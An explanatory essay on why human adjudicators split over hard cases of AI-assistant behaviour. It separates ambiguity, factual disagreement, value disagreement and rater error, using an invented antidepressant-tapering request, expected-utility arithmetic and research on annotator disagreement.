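# Why adjudicators of hard AI cases disagree: telling unclear cases, different factual beliefs and different values apart

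## What are the possible sources of a split over how an AI should behave?

Companies that build AI chat assistants write guidance on how the assistants should behave, in documents such as model specifications, constitutions and safety policies. No document foresees every request, so the companies also ask people, called adjudicators, to judge particular situations. A hard case is a situation in which the guidance gives no clear answer, or in which thoughtful people give different ones. Adjudicators often split over what the assistant should do in hard cases.

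A split can arise in many ways. In an invented example, a man tells a chat assistant that he has taken an antidepressant for two years, feels well and wants to stop. He asks for a week-by-week schedule for reducing the dose. Ten people read his message and vote on whether the assistant should give him one. Six vote yes and four vote no.

Suppose first that the voters made different assumptions about the man's situation. The message contains nothing about a doctor. Six readers assumed that a doctor had agreed to the plan and that the man wanted something to follow between appointments, while the other four assumed he was doing this alone. If all ten learned that his doctor had approved the plan and saw him every month, they would all vote yes.

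Now suppose everyone knows he is acting alone. Six of the ten expect that a man who gets a refusal will stop taking the pills altogether that evening, which can cause withdrawal symptoms, and they would rather he reduced the dose slowly. The other four expect him to go back to the doctor who prescribed the drug. Good evidence about what people do after a refusal would persuade one side to agree with the other.

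Or suppose all ten know he is acting alone and expect that, given a schedule, most such men will stop more safely, but a few who would otherwise have stayed on the drug will stop and relapse. They still disagree, though none of them is waiting for more information. Six think an adult who asks a plain question about his own treatment should get an answer, while four think an assistant that cannot examine him should have no part in harming those few.

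The vote is six to four each time. A real panel would probably contain some of each.

### Who adjudicates, and where the verdicts go

Many adjudicators are annotators, people who are paid to label AI outputs. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators label training data, supply reward signals during training and make it possible to evaluate the trained model. Language models now do some of this labelling too. A developer who settles splits by majority vote would record the antidepressant case as a "yes", and training would push the assistant towards giving schedules.

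The four dissenting votes can be lost at that point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of AI replies. Preferences diverged on about 39 per cent of the pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers then trained reward models, which learn from such comparisons to score replies. The models favoured one reply about as strongly where the annotators had disagreed as where they had agreed. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object that majority voting can discard the judgment of the people who know most about the matter, as it would if one of the four who voted no were the panel's only pharmacist.

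Verdicts on hard cases can also change the guidance itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how OpenAI modifies individual elements of the Model Spec, its published guidance for its models, as it learns from deployment and public feedback. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. Misreading the cause of a split does more damage when it changes a rule than when it produces a single wrong label, because the amended rule applies to every later conversation it covers.

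### Five sources

The missing doctor is an example of *case ambiguity*, in which the description leaves open a fact that would change the verdict. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example from hate speech labelling. A post contains a slur that the people it targets have reclaimed, and whether the post is hateful depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may not know. Missing facts that would not change anyone's vote, such as the man's height, do not make a case ambiguous.

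*Rule ambiguity* arises when the case is clear but the guidance can be applied to it in more than one way. Suppose a rule permits "general health information" and forbids "personal medical advice". Giving a standard table of dose reductions to a man who intends to follow it tomorrow could be read as either. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Annotators labelling each name as a place or an organisation will disagree unless the instructions specify how to treat a city that stands for a government.

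A *factual split* is a disagreement that would end if the adjudicators held the same beliefs about the facts and about what each action would lead to. It is easy to confuse with case ambiguity because both involve questions of fact. The practical difference is who can supply the answer. The case's writer can clear up an ambiguity about the doctor by adding a line, but a line about what men in his position tend to do after a refusal would only stipulate an answer to a question about the world.

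A *value split* would remain even if the adjudicators read the case the same way and shared all relevant factual beliefs. They weigh the consequences differently or disagree about duties, for example about whether the assistant may take part in a risky plan at all.

The remaining source is *rater error*, a verdict that comes from inattention, a slip or a misunderstanding of the task. One of the four may have voted no because he thought the question was whether the man ought to stop his medication. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes labels assigned for invalid reasons like these from genuine variation in human judgment. The amount of error to expect is hard to estimate. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses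 around 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. That figure is only a loose guide to error, because a rater who is torn may answer differently on different days without making a mistake, and one who has misunderstood the task may repeat the same mistake consistently.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that widespread disagreement among annotators is more likely to result from unclear instructions or material that lacks enough information than from annotator error. They point to managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

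### A definition by intervention

Most of these definitions depend on how the votes would change if one thing were different. In general, a split comes from a source to the extent that making that source the same for everyone would close the split.

"To the extent" can be given a rough number. Six yes votes and four no votes make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of people who disagree. Suppose that somebody tells the whole panel that a doctor has approved the plan, and the vote moves to nine against one. Now 9 × 1 = 9 disagreeing pairs remain. The intervention has removed 15 of the 24, or about 63 per cent of the disagreement, so to that extent the split came from the missing doctor. (These numbers are as invented as the case, and counting pairs is only one way to measure a split.)

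The answer depends on which missing detail the panel is given. If the panel is told instead that no doctor knows of the plan, the vote might stay at six to four, because the adjudicators' different expectations about a refusal now matter. A careful test therefore tries both versions.

The shares of a split due to each source also don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Each of the four who voted no might believe both that the man is acting alone and that a refusal would send him to his doctor. If they would vote yes after dropping either belief, correcting either one closes the whole split, so each source accounts for all of it. If they would vote yes only after dropping both, correcting one belief changes no votes, but correcting both changes all four. A developer who asks what percentage of a split is "about values" therefore can't assume that the rest is the share due to other sources.

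Nobody can really give ten people the same values, such as the same weights for autonomy and protection. In practice, a value split is therefore whatever disagreement remains once the case is clear and the adjudicators agree on the facts. Philosophers dispute whether facts and values can be separated cleanly enough to conclude that the remaining disagreement is about values.

### Belief and attitude

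The distinction between factual and value splits is much older than chat assistants. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson set it out in an essay written in 1941 and later collected in *Facts and Values* (1963). People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, so that both cannot be satisfied, and neither will let the matter rest. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to dine together, one of whom wants a restaurant that the other dislikes.

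Most arguments about what is right involve disagreements in both attitude and belief. In another of Stevenson's examples, a union wants higher wages and the company resists. They have opposed attitudes to the raise, and may also disagree about the cost of living or what the company can afford. Their attitudes determine which beliefs matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the raise. The same test of relevance applies to facts in a hard case. The panel could be evenly divided over the antidepressant's price without that disagreement contributing to the split over the schedule.

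Stevenson also anticipated the definition by intervention. In a 1937 paper, where he still wrote "interest" for "attitude", he called some disagreements in interest "rooted in disagreement in belief", because the parties would often cease to disagree if they knew the nature and consequences of the thing in dispute. Other disagreements don't depend on belief in this way. Two people arguing about whether a public dole would be good may still disagree after discovering all of its consequences, because one is sympathetic by nature and the other cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a neater illustration from his *Ethics and Language* (1944), in which a chess expert opens weakly against a novice, either because he thinks the move is strong or because he is being kind. His play may change if either his beliefs about the move or his wish to win varies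 while the other is held constant.

Stevenson thought it logically possible for two people to share every belief, reason without error and still disagree morally, but he would not guess how often this happens. He found it useful to assume that agreement in belief will bring agreement in attitude, because this leads people to look for discrepancies in their beliefs, but he saw no evidence that made the assumption probable. It is just as unclear how many of a particular panel's moral disagreements would remain if its members agreed on all the facts.

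Stevenson's account fits adjudication imperfectly. His disputants want to change each other's minds, whereas annotators usually vote alone and may never learn that anyone disagreed. His "attitude" is also broader than "value": in a second version of the dole example, one man is poor and unemployed, the other is rich, and self-interest divides them. A split that survives agreement on the facts could therefore come from self-interest or something similar rather than from different values. Stevenson also counts disagreements about what people want as disagreements in belief, such as when two people differ over whether most voters favour a tax. An adjudicator who votes yes because "most users would want the schedule" is likewise making a factual claim, which a poll could refute. One can use these distinctions without accepting his view that moral judgments chiefly express and influence attitudes.

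### How surveys of annotator disagreement divide the ground

Researchers on language data have made their own lists of sources of disagreement, mostly without reference to this philosophy. Many start from a scheme by Aroyo and Welty (2015), which *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* presents as task ambiguity, input ambiguity and annotator attitude. Basile and colleagues (2021) named the annotator, the data and the context, according to *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), and Uma and colleagues (2021) added annotator error and imprecise labelling schemes. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which is about judging whether one sentence follows from another, mentions annotators' background knowledge in its version of Aroyo and Welty's scheme.

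The table matches four of these schemes with the five sources. The match is approximate.

| Scheme | Case ambiguity | Rule ambiguity | Factual split | Value split | Rater error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | Impossibility | Ambiguity | Part of subjectivity | Part of subjectivity | Error |
| Xu and Jurgens | Data factors | Task factors | No category | Moral values, personality, group identity | Inconsistent or strategic answers |
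| Zhang and colleagues | Underspecified request | No category | No category | Tastes in style, views on refusals | Errors in a reply that some annotators miss |
| *From Disagreement to Understanding* | Ambiguous input | Unclear guidelines | Background knowledge | No category | Differences in understanding the task |

None of the four has a separate heading for beliefs about consequences. Oesterling and colleagues, who sort disagreement into operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, also leave them out. Harvey and colleagues come close to giving these beliefs a heading, but they define subjectivity as dependence on "implicit values, beliefs, opinions, or assumptions", which puts the second and third versions of the antidepressant panel in the same category. They suggest better instructions and a refined labelling scheme for that category, but neither would give the panel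 information about what the man will do after a refusal.

The omission probably reflects the tasks that these researchers study. Marking a post as toxic mostly means describing the text, whereas judging an assistant's reply also means considering what might happen next. In one example from the data of Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects the idea and the other starts to list methods. Annotators might disagree about whether such methods injure animals, or they might agree about the injuries but differ over how much they matter. Zhang and colleagues file the example under "safety", which covers both kinds of disagreement.

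Differences in knowledge appear in this literature, but often under headings about the annotator's identity. Xu and Jurgens report that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and list this finding under group identity. Some of that difference may well reflect values, but some presumably arises because the insiders know what the words mean locally. Similarly, a nurse on the antidepressant panel may vote differently from the others because she has seen what patients do when someone turns them away.

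## Why can the same verdicts hide different sources?

A single yes or no can come from many combinations of beliefs and values. In a simple model, a verdict is the result of a sum with three ingredients: how likely the adjudicator thinks each reading of the case is, how likely she thinks each consequence is under that reading, and how much each consequence matters to her.

### A verdict as a sum

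For each reading, the adjudicator asks how much more likely each consequence becomes if the assistant answers instead of refusing. She multiplies that change by the weight she gives the consequence, with negative weights for harms, and adds up the products. Then she averages over the readings according to how likely she thinks each one is:

$$V = \sum_r P(r) \sum_c d(c,r)\, w(c)$$

Here P(r) is the probability of reading r, d(c,r) is the change in the probability of consequence c under that reading, and w(c) is the weight of c. She votes yes if V is positive and no if it is negative. Economists call this kind of rule subjective expected utility. It needn't describe a conscious process.

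In one reading of the antidepressant case, everyone knows that the man is acting alone. We can suppose that only two consequences matter. An answer may prevent him from stopping the pills abruptly, and it may lead him to skip a visit to his doctor. The value of answering is then p·B − q·H, where p is the chance that an answer prevents an abrupt stop, B is the weight of that benefit, q is the chance that an answer leads him to skip the doctor, and H is the weight of that harm.

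Ada votes yes. She puts the probability of the benefit (p) at 0.5 and of the harm (q) at 0.2, and gives both a weight of 10, so her total is 5 − 2 = +3. Bill votes no. He puts p at 0.2 and q at 0.4, and gives the benefit a weight of 10 but the harm a weight of 15, so his total is 2 − 6 = −4. They differ in both beliefs and values. Combining one person's beliefs with the other's weights shows how much each difference matters.

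| | Ada's weights | Bill's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's beliefs | +3 | +2 |
| Bill's beliefs | −2 | −4 |

If Bill adopted Ada's beliefs but kept his own weights, his total would rise to +2 and he would vote yes. If he adopted her weights but kept his own beliefs, his total would be −2 and he would still vote no. Ada would also change her vote if she adopted Bill's beliefs, but not if she adopted his weights. Their disagreement looks factual, even though Bill cares more about the harm than Ada does.

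But that conclusion depends on which beliefs they come to share. Suppose good evidence puts the truth halfway between their estimates, with p at 0.35 and q at 0.3. Ada's total is then +0.5 and Bill's is −1, so they still disagree, and only their values divide them. Ada votes yes whenever p is greater than q, while Bill does so only when p is more than one and a half times q. If their shared beliefs put p between those two thresholds, they will still disagree. Nobody can be sure that evidence would settle this disagreement without some idea of what it will show.

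### How much of the gap is due to beliefs?

Ada's and Bill's totals are 7 points apart. How much of that gap is due to beliefs and how much to values depends on which difference one removes first. If Bill gets Ada's beliefs first, his total rises from −4 to +2, and her weights then raise it to +3, so beliefs account for 6 points and values for 1. If he gets her weights first, his total rises from −4 to −2, and her beliefs then raise it to +3, so beliefs account for 5 points and values for 2.

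The shares change with the order in which the differences are removed because the model multiplies beliefs by weights. Bill's probability that the man will skip the doctor is 0.2 higher than Ada's, and he gives that harm 5 more points of weight. The product of these differences, 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, exists only because Bill differs from Ada in both ways. Removing either difference removes that point, so it counts toward the share of whichever is removed first.

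The same problem arises whenever people explain the gap between two results by replacing inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with it in forecasting. The inputs' shares always add up to the full gap, but replacing the inputs in a different order can materially change each share. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), no order is better justified in theory than the others, and a popular solution is to average over all of them. For Ada and Bill, averaging attributes 5.5 points of the gap to beliefs and 1.5 to values.

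This average is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this method has in combination. The shares add up to the total, they don't depend on the order, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares are linear in the outcome, so doubling every score doubles every share. When two inputs are multiplied together, as Bill's q and H are, the method splits their joint effect equally. That is a reasonable convention, but we can't observe that half of the shared point belongs to Bill's beliefs.

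One can also average over the individual numbers. Bill's lower p then accounts for 3 points of the gap, his higher q for 2.5 and his heavier H for 1.5, while B accounts for none because he and Ada agree on it. These are shares of the gap in totals, though, and can be a poor guide to votes. Correcting either p or q alone would bring Bill to −1, and he would still vote no. A study that corrected only the belief with the largest share would therefore not change his vote.

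### When only the reading differs

Two adjudicators could also agree about consequences and weights but make different guesses about the man's situation. Both might think answering is worth +6 if a doctor is involved and −2 if not. (Those totals could come from weights of 10 for both consequences, with p = 0.6 and q = 0 when there is a doctor, and p = 0.2 and q = 0.4 when there isn't.) If one thinks the probability that a doctor is involved is 0.5, her total is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = +2. If the other thinks it is 0.1, his total is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2.

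They produce one yes and one no, just as Ada and Bill did. Anyone who shares their view of the consequences will vote yes if they give the doctor a probability above 0.25. An extra line in the case that settled the question about the doctor would make these two agree, because both would move to +6 or both to −2. The same line would not resolve Ada and Bill's disagreement, because they already know that the man is acting alone.

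Case writers can't remove every such gap. Weber, in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, points out that any scenario a researcher describes will be incomplete, because real decisions have so much context. The economist Charles Manski, whose work she discusses, therefore makes assumptions about both respondents' preferences and what they expect the missing details to be. In the model, the probabilities of the different readings represent those expectations.

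Rule ambiguity can enter in the same place when adjudicators apply guidance. One may think it 80 per cent likely that "personal medical advice" covers a standard table of dose reductions, while another thinks it 20 per cent likely. Rater error enters differently, for example when an adjudicator's total is positive but she votes no because she misread the question.

### Why votes cannot separate beliefs from values

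Nobody can infer Bill's total of −4 from his "no" alone, or his beliefs from that total. An adjudicator who shared all of Ada's beliefs but gave the harm a weight of 45 would also reach 5 − 9 = −4. She would disagree with Ada only about values, whereas most of the gap between Bill and Ada comes from beliefs.

Economists face this problem when they try to infer what people want from what they choose. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they split the money that way, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness.

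Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three want only to maximise their own money, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the three types have different expectations about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. He calculates that the best offer is exactly half for four of the six types. Two of those four are selfish and offer half because they expect the other player to reject a lower offer. We therefore can't tell from an even offer whether the proposer is fair.

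Researchers have usually handled this problem by assuming that everyone's expectations are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible in many settings and shows how a wrong assumption about expectations can mislead. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they predict what more schooling would earn them. A researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns to schooling. Developers would make a similar mistake if they read every split among adjudicators as a difference in values, because they would be assuming that everyone on the panel expects the same consequences.

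Collecting more choices doesn't necessarily help separate beliefs from values. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes the general difficulty that different beliefs can explain the same choices if the weights on outcomes are rescaled to compensate. For example, if a state of the world becomes half as likely but everything that happens in it matters twice as much, the products of probability and weight stay the same, and so does every choice that depends on them.

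His main example adapts one from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A woman's husband is paralysed, and she thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers a policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. Anyone who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would infer that she gave him a 90 per cent chance of recovering. She will pay so little because an extra dollar is worth far more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

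Researchers can avoid the difficulty by assuming that the same outcome matters equally in every state of the world. A rich enough set of choices then reveals beliefs. This assumption is reasonable for people with no stake in the event, but harder to defend for adjudicators. An adjudicator might mind a skipped appointment much more if the man has a history of severe depression than if he doesn't.

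Tsakas notes that some theorists see no real problem in being unable to tell which combination of beliefs and values lies behind a set of choices, because every combination that fits the choices also predicts the same choices. Their reasoning holds for a developer who only wants to predict how a panel will vote while its beliefs stay the same. But a developer deciding whether to study what men do after a refusal needs to know what the adjudicators actually believe. Manski recommends asking people directly for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices.

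### When agreement is hollow

Suppose two adjudicators both vote to give the man his schedule. One thinks that men who see how slow a safe reduction is tend to give up and stay on the drug, which she considers the better outcome. She assigns a weight of +10 to his staying on the drug and thinks the schedule makes that 0.3 more likely, for a total of +3. The other thinks that people stay on these drugs too long and that the schedule will help the man come off his. He assigns the same outcome a weight of −10 and thinks the schedule makes it 0.3 less likely, which also comes to +3. They vote the same way because their disagreement about what will happen offsets their disagreement about what would be good.

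In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what they prefer but not on their reasons. He describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, and hopes the old way of life will disappear. The rest expect only a little more traffic and convenience, and want the old way of life to survive. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their unanimity as a reason to fund the bridge.

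He criticises the Pareto principle, which holds that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, anyone judging on the society's behalf should prefer it too. In his view, such a judge needs reasons, and a bare preference isn't one. The reasons have to come from the people themselves, and here they conflict. The judge may still favour the bridge, but only by siding with one group's reasons.

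*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a sharper example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At exactly 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = +0.10 to each man, so both prefer to fight. If they agreed that the chances were even, it would be worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 to each, and both would prefer not to fight.

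Gilboa and colleagues therefore ask society to follow unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different condition, that there be a single belief that, if everyone held it, would justify the choice for each of them. The duel fails this condition because each man needs a better than 83 per cent chance of winning, and no single belief about the duel can give both of them that. Gilboa and his colleagues treat beliefs and tastes differently because, they argue, tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken.

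Mongin goes further and objects even when there is no uncertainty. In another version of his example, everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life destroyed and dislike the poor becoming more comfortable, while the "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable and regret losing the traditional way of life. Each group thinks its gain outweighs its loss, so both support the bridge. Mongin still calls their unanimity spurious.

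These two kinds of agreement are fragile in different ways, which matters for someone writing guidance. Clear evidence about what the schedule does would turn one of the two antidepressant voters against it, whichever way the evidence pointed. The cynics and sentimentalists have nothing to learn about the bridge, so their agreement is safer. But it would break down over a project that brought comfort without destroying traditions, and a rule based on their joint vote might well cover such a project.

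People can also share a belief that their combined evidence contradicts, so counting their votes can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, replacing it afterwards. Neither sees the other's ball. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both answer odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other drew a black one, so the observer should conclude that the total is two, which is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects on related grounds that the condition in Gilboa and colleagues' 2004 paper can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know. Adjudicators who vote alone face the same risk, since each may know something the others don't.

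### What the sum leaves out

The model assumes that people have definite probabilities. Manski considers that they may not, and suggests letting them give ranges. If Ada could say only that q lies between 0.1 and 0.6, her total could be anywhere from +4 to −1, and the model would not determine her vote. Two people with the same range and the same weights might vote differently because one is more cautious.

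More importantly, the model leaves out adjudicators who don't decide by weighing consequences. Whatever p and q are, someone who thinks an assistant must never give out dosing schedules votes no, and someone who thinks an adult is always owed an answer votes yes. Mongin observes that only probabilities and utilities can justify a ranking in expected utility theory. The model therefore has to represent such a duty as some kind of weight.

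Giving the harm an enormous weight is one way to do this, but it gets some cases wrong. If there were no chance that the man would skip his doctor, q would be zero and H would no longer matter, however large it was. An adjudicator who merely dreaded that harm would then vote yes, while one who obeyed a prohibition would still vote no. The formula p·B − q·H − D, where D is a fixed penalty for the act of answering, describes the second adjudicator better. With B at 10, the consequences can never be worth more than +10, so a penalty of 12 guarantees a no vote.

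Including her on a panel can make factual disagreement look like a better explanation than it is. Suppose she has Bill's beliefs, Ada's weights and a penalty of 12. Her total is −14, which is 17 points below Ada's, and in the model 5 of those points come from beliefs. A researcher who asked about her expectations would find that they differ from Ada's. But correcting them would only raise her total to −9, and she would still vote no, so her split with Ada is a value split.

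But many duties are conditional. An adjudicator may ignore p and q but refuse all schedules unless a doctor has agreed to the plan. If the description doesn't mention a doctor, she votes no, as does the reader who gave the doctor a probability of 0.1. Adding a line that says a doctor has approved the plan would change both votes to yes.

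## What can the pattern of verdicts show without asking for reasons?

Votes on a single case can't separate an adjudicator's beliefs from her values. Researchers can learn more from verdicts by asking for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a yes or no, studying how one person judges many cases, or having her judge the same case twice. None of these methods requires her to explain her verdicts, which saves money and avoids relying on stated reasons that may not match how she decided.

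### Ratings as ranges

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked raters to mark the lowest and highest points on a scale that they would accept for an item. The interface, modeled on an earlier tool called Goldilocks, showed examples already placed on the scale, and raters moved a slider along them to find one end of the range and then the other. Chen and Zhang preferred ranges to asking raters directly how confident they were because people are generally bad at estimating their own uncertainty.

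A rater who can't decide where an item belongs should mark a wide range. Raters who are sure of themselves but disagree with each other should mark narrow ranges in different places. Chen and Zhang therefore measure ambiguity by the width of the ranges. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and rater i marks a range from l to u, the ambiguity of an item with N raters is the average width:

$$M_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

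Disagreement depends on how little the ranges overlap. For each pair of raters, the share of i's range that j's range covers is

$$O_{ij} = \frac{\max(\min(u_i,u_j) - \max(l_i,l_j),\ 0)}{u_i - l_i}$$

Wide ranges overlap more often by chance, so this share needs a correction. If j had placed her range at random, it would cover on average a share of i's range equal to its own width. Subtracting that width leaves the overlap beyond chance. The disagreement score adds this up over the other raters, averages it over everyone and reverses the sign:

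$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \left[O_{ij} - (u_j - l_j)\right]$$

A score above zero means that the ranges overlap less than random ones would.

Suppose three adjudicators rate how acceptable it would be to give the man in the antidepressant case his schedule, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Adjudicator | Range | Width | Overlap beyond chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
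| Cara | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | Dev: 0.5 − 0.4; Eve: 0 − 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Dev | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | Cara: 0.25 − 0.2; Eve: 0 − 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Eve | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | Cara: 0 − 0.2; Dev: 0 − 0.4 | −0.60 |

The ambiguity score is 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27, and the disagreement score is 0.85 ÷ 3, or about 0.28. Overlap isn't symmetric, since Dev accepts half of Cara's range while Cara accepts only a quarter of his.

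Overlap can't fall below zero, so with the correction for chance, the disagreement score for two ranges that don't overlap depends only on how wide they are. Two people who mark 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 get a score of 0.5. Two who mark 0 to 0.1 and 0.9 to 1 get only 0.1, although they are further apart and more certain.

### Matching the remedy to the score

Chen and Zhang use the scores to decide what to do about each item. If ambiguity is high, somebody adds context. If disagreement is high, a small group discusses the item and writes a guideline, which goes into the instructions for later raters.

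They tried this on 50 pairs of words, which raters judged for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which raters judged for toxicity. The context was a sentence that used the word or the earlier comment that the comment answered. Different workers rated the items in their original form, with context, and with the new guidelines, which works out at five raters per item in each condition.

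For the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced the ambiguity score by 21.4 per cent on the word task and 25.7 per cent on the toxicity task. For the tenth of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced the disagreement score by 22.2 per cent on the word task and 11.2 per cent on the toxicity task.

However, a tenth of 50 is only five items. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score less extremely when new people rate them, even if nothing else has changed. The other remedy is a rough control for this. Guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones. The effects are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

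Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity on both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.06 per cent for the word pairs and 3.54 per cent for the comments. Neither rise was significant at the 0.01 level the researchers had chosen beforehand. If the effect is real, it makes sense, because Ada and Bill might both hesitate over a message that leaves out the doctor, then disagree firmly once they know the man is acting alone.

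Chen and Zhang also simulated a targeted policy that added context to the most ambiguous items, added guidelines to the most disputed ones and kept the original ratings for the rest. Both scores fell on average, but not significantly, perhaps because the policy changed at most a fifth of the items. Their context was easier to find than it would be in practice, because they took it from existing sources and simulated the search by withholding it from the first group of raters.

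### What a range can hide

A wide range shows that a rater is unsure, but not necessarily because the case is unclear. Ada might know everything about the man's situation and still mark a wide range because she can't say whether the chance that he skips his doctor is nearer 0.1 or 0.6, or because she is torn between respecting his choice and protecting him. Either way, adding another line about him to the case may not narrow her range.

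Raters can also fill a gap in the case without noticing it. When Chen and Zhang added context to the pair "bank" and "money", the ranges became wider. The sentence for "bank" was about a river. The original raters had probably been surer about the pair because they hadn't considered that meaning.

In that example, people seem to have made the same assumption. The method does worse when they confidently make different ones. Suppose six of the ten people judging the antidepressant case assume a doctor is involved and mark 0.8 to 0.95, while the other four assume the man is alone and mark 0.05 to 0.2. The average width is only 0.15, so nobody would think to add context, even though one line about the doctor might lead all ten to agree.

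The disagreement score is misleading here too. It comes to −2.85, so the ranges overlap more than random ones would, because the complete agreement within each camp outweighs the lack of overlap between the camps. If all ten people had marked the same range, the score would be −7.65. The case could still rank among the most disputed if people mostly agreed about the others. A group would then discuss it and write a new guideline, when supplying the missing fact would have been enough.

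Confident raters are common in at least one kind of task. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose more than one label when they judged how one sentence related to another, but they chose only one in 83 per cent of responses. The researchers concluded that much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from each person's own uncertainty. In such a task, the width of people's ranges would reveal little about why they disagree.

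The word "disagreement" also covers several sources. Chen and Zhang use it for both different perspectives and unclear instructions, and people who expected different consequences would mark different ranges too. The success of their guidelines doesn't show which source caused the disagreement, because raters can follow a guideline such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" whether or not they agree with it.

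### Fitting a model to each adjudicator

An adjudicator's verdicts on many different cases may reveal their habits. Oesterling and colleagues look for these habits by fitting a simple model, called an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's past labels.

The researchers first built a vocabulary for describing texts. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, list the words and phrases that mattered to safety in a safety dataset called BeaverTails, then merged similar entries into 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". Software marked which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average. The researchers want these marks to be purely factual, so that any difference between two annotators' models comes from how the annotators treat the same facts.

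They then fit one of two kinds of model to the labels. One adds up weights to estimate the probability that the annotator will call a text unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k c_k)}}, \qquad w_k \geq 0$$

Here c is 1 if concept k is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is that concept's weight. No weight can be negative, so a concept can only make a text look less safe. The constant b is normally negative, so a text with no worrying concepts counts as safe. In the model of GPT-4o's own labels on BeaverTails, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "danger" only 0.08.

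The alternative is a list of rules, each naming one or more concepts, and a text counts as unsafe if any rule applies. One of GPT-4o's rules applied whenever "substances" and "harm" were both present. To compare two annotators, the researchers list the rules or concepts that appear in only one annotator's model.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to labels from five language models on two datasets, which gives 20 results. The paper's abstract says the fitted models reproduce an annotator's verdicts with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but only five of the 20 results are above that level. Accuracy ranged from 71 to 83 per cent on BeaverTails and from 74 to 80 per cent on WildGuardMix. The rule lists also missed between 22 and 53 per cent of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe, depending on the annotator and dataset. When a rule appears in one annotator's model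 but not in another's, the annotators may differ, or one of the models may fit badly.

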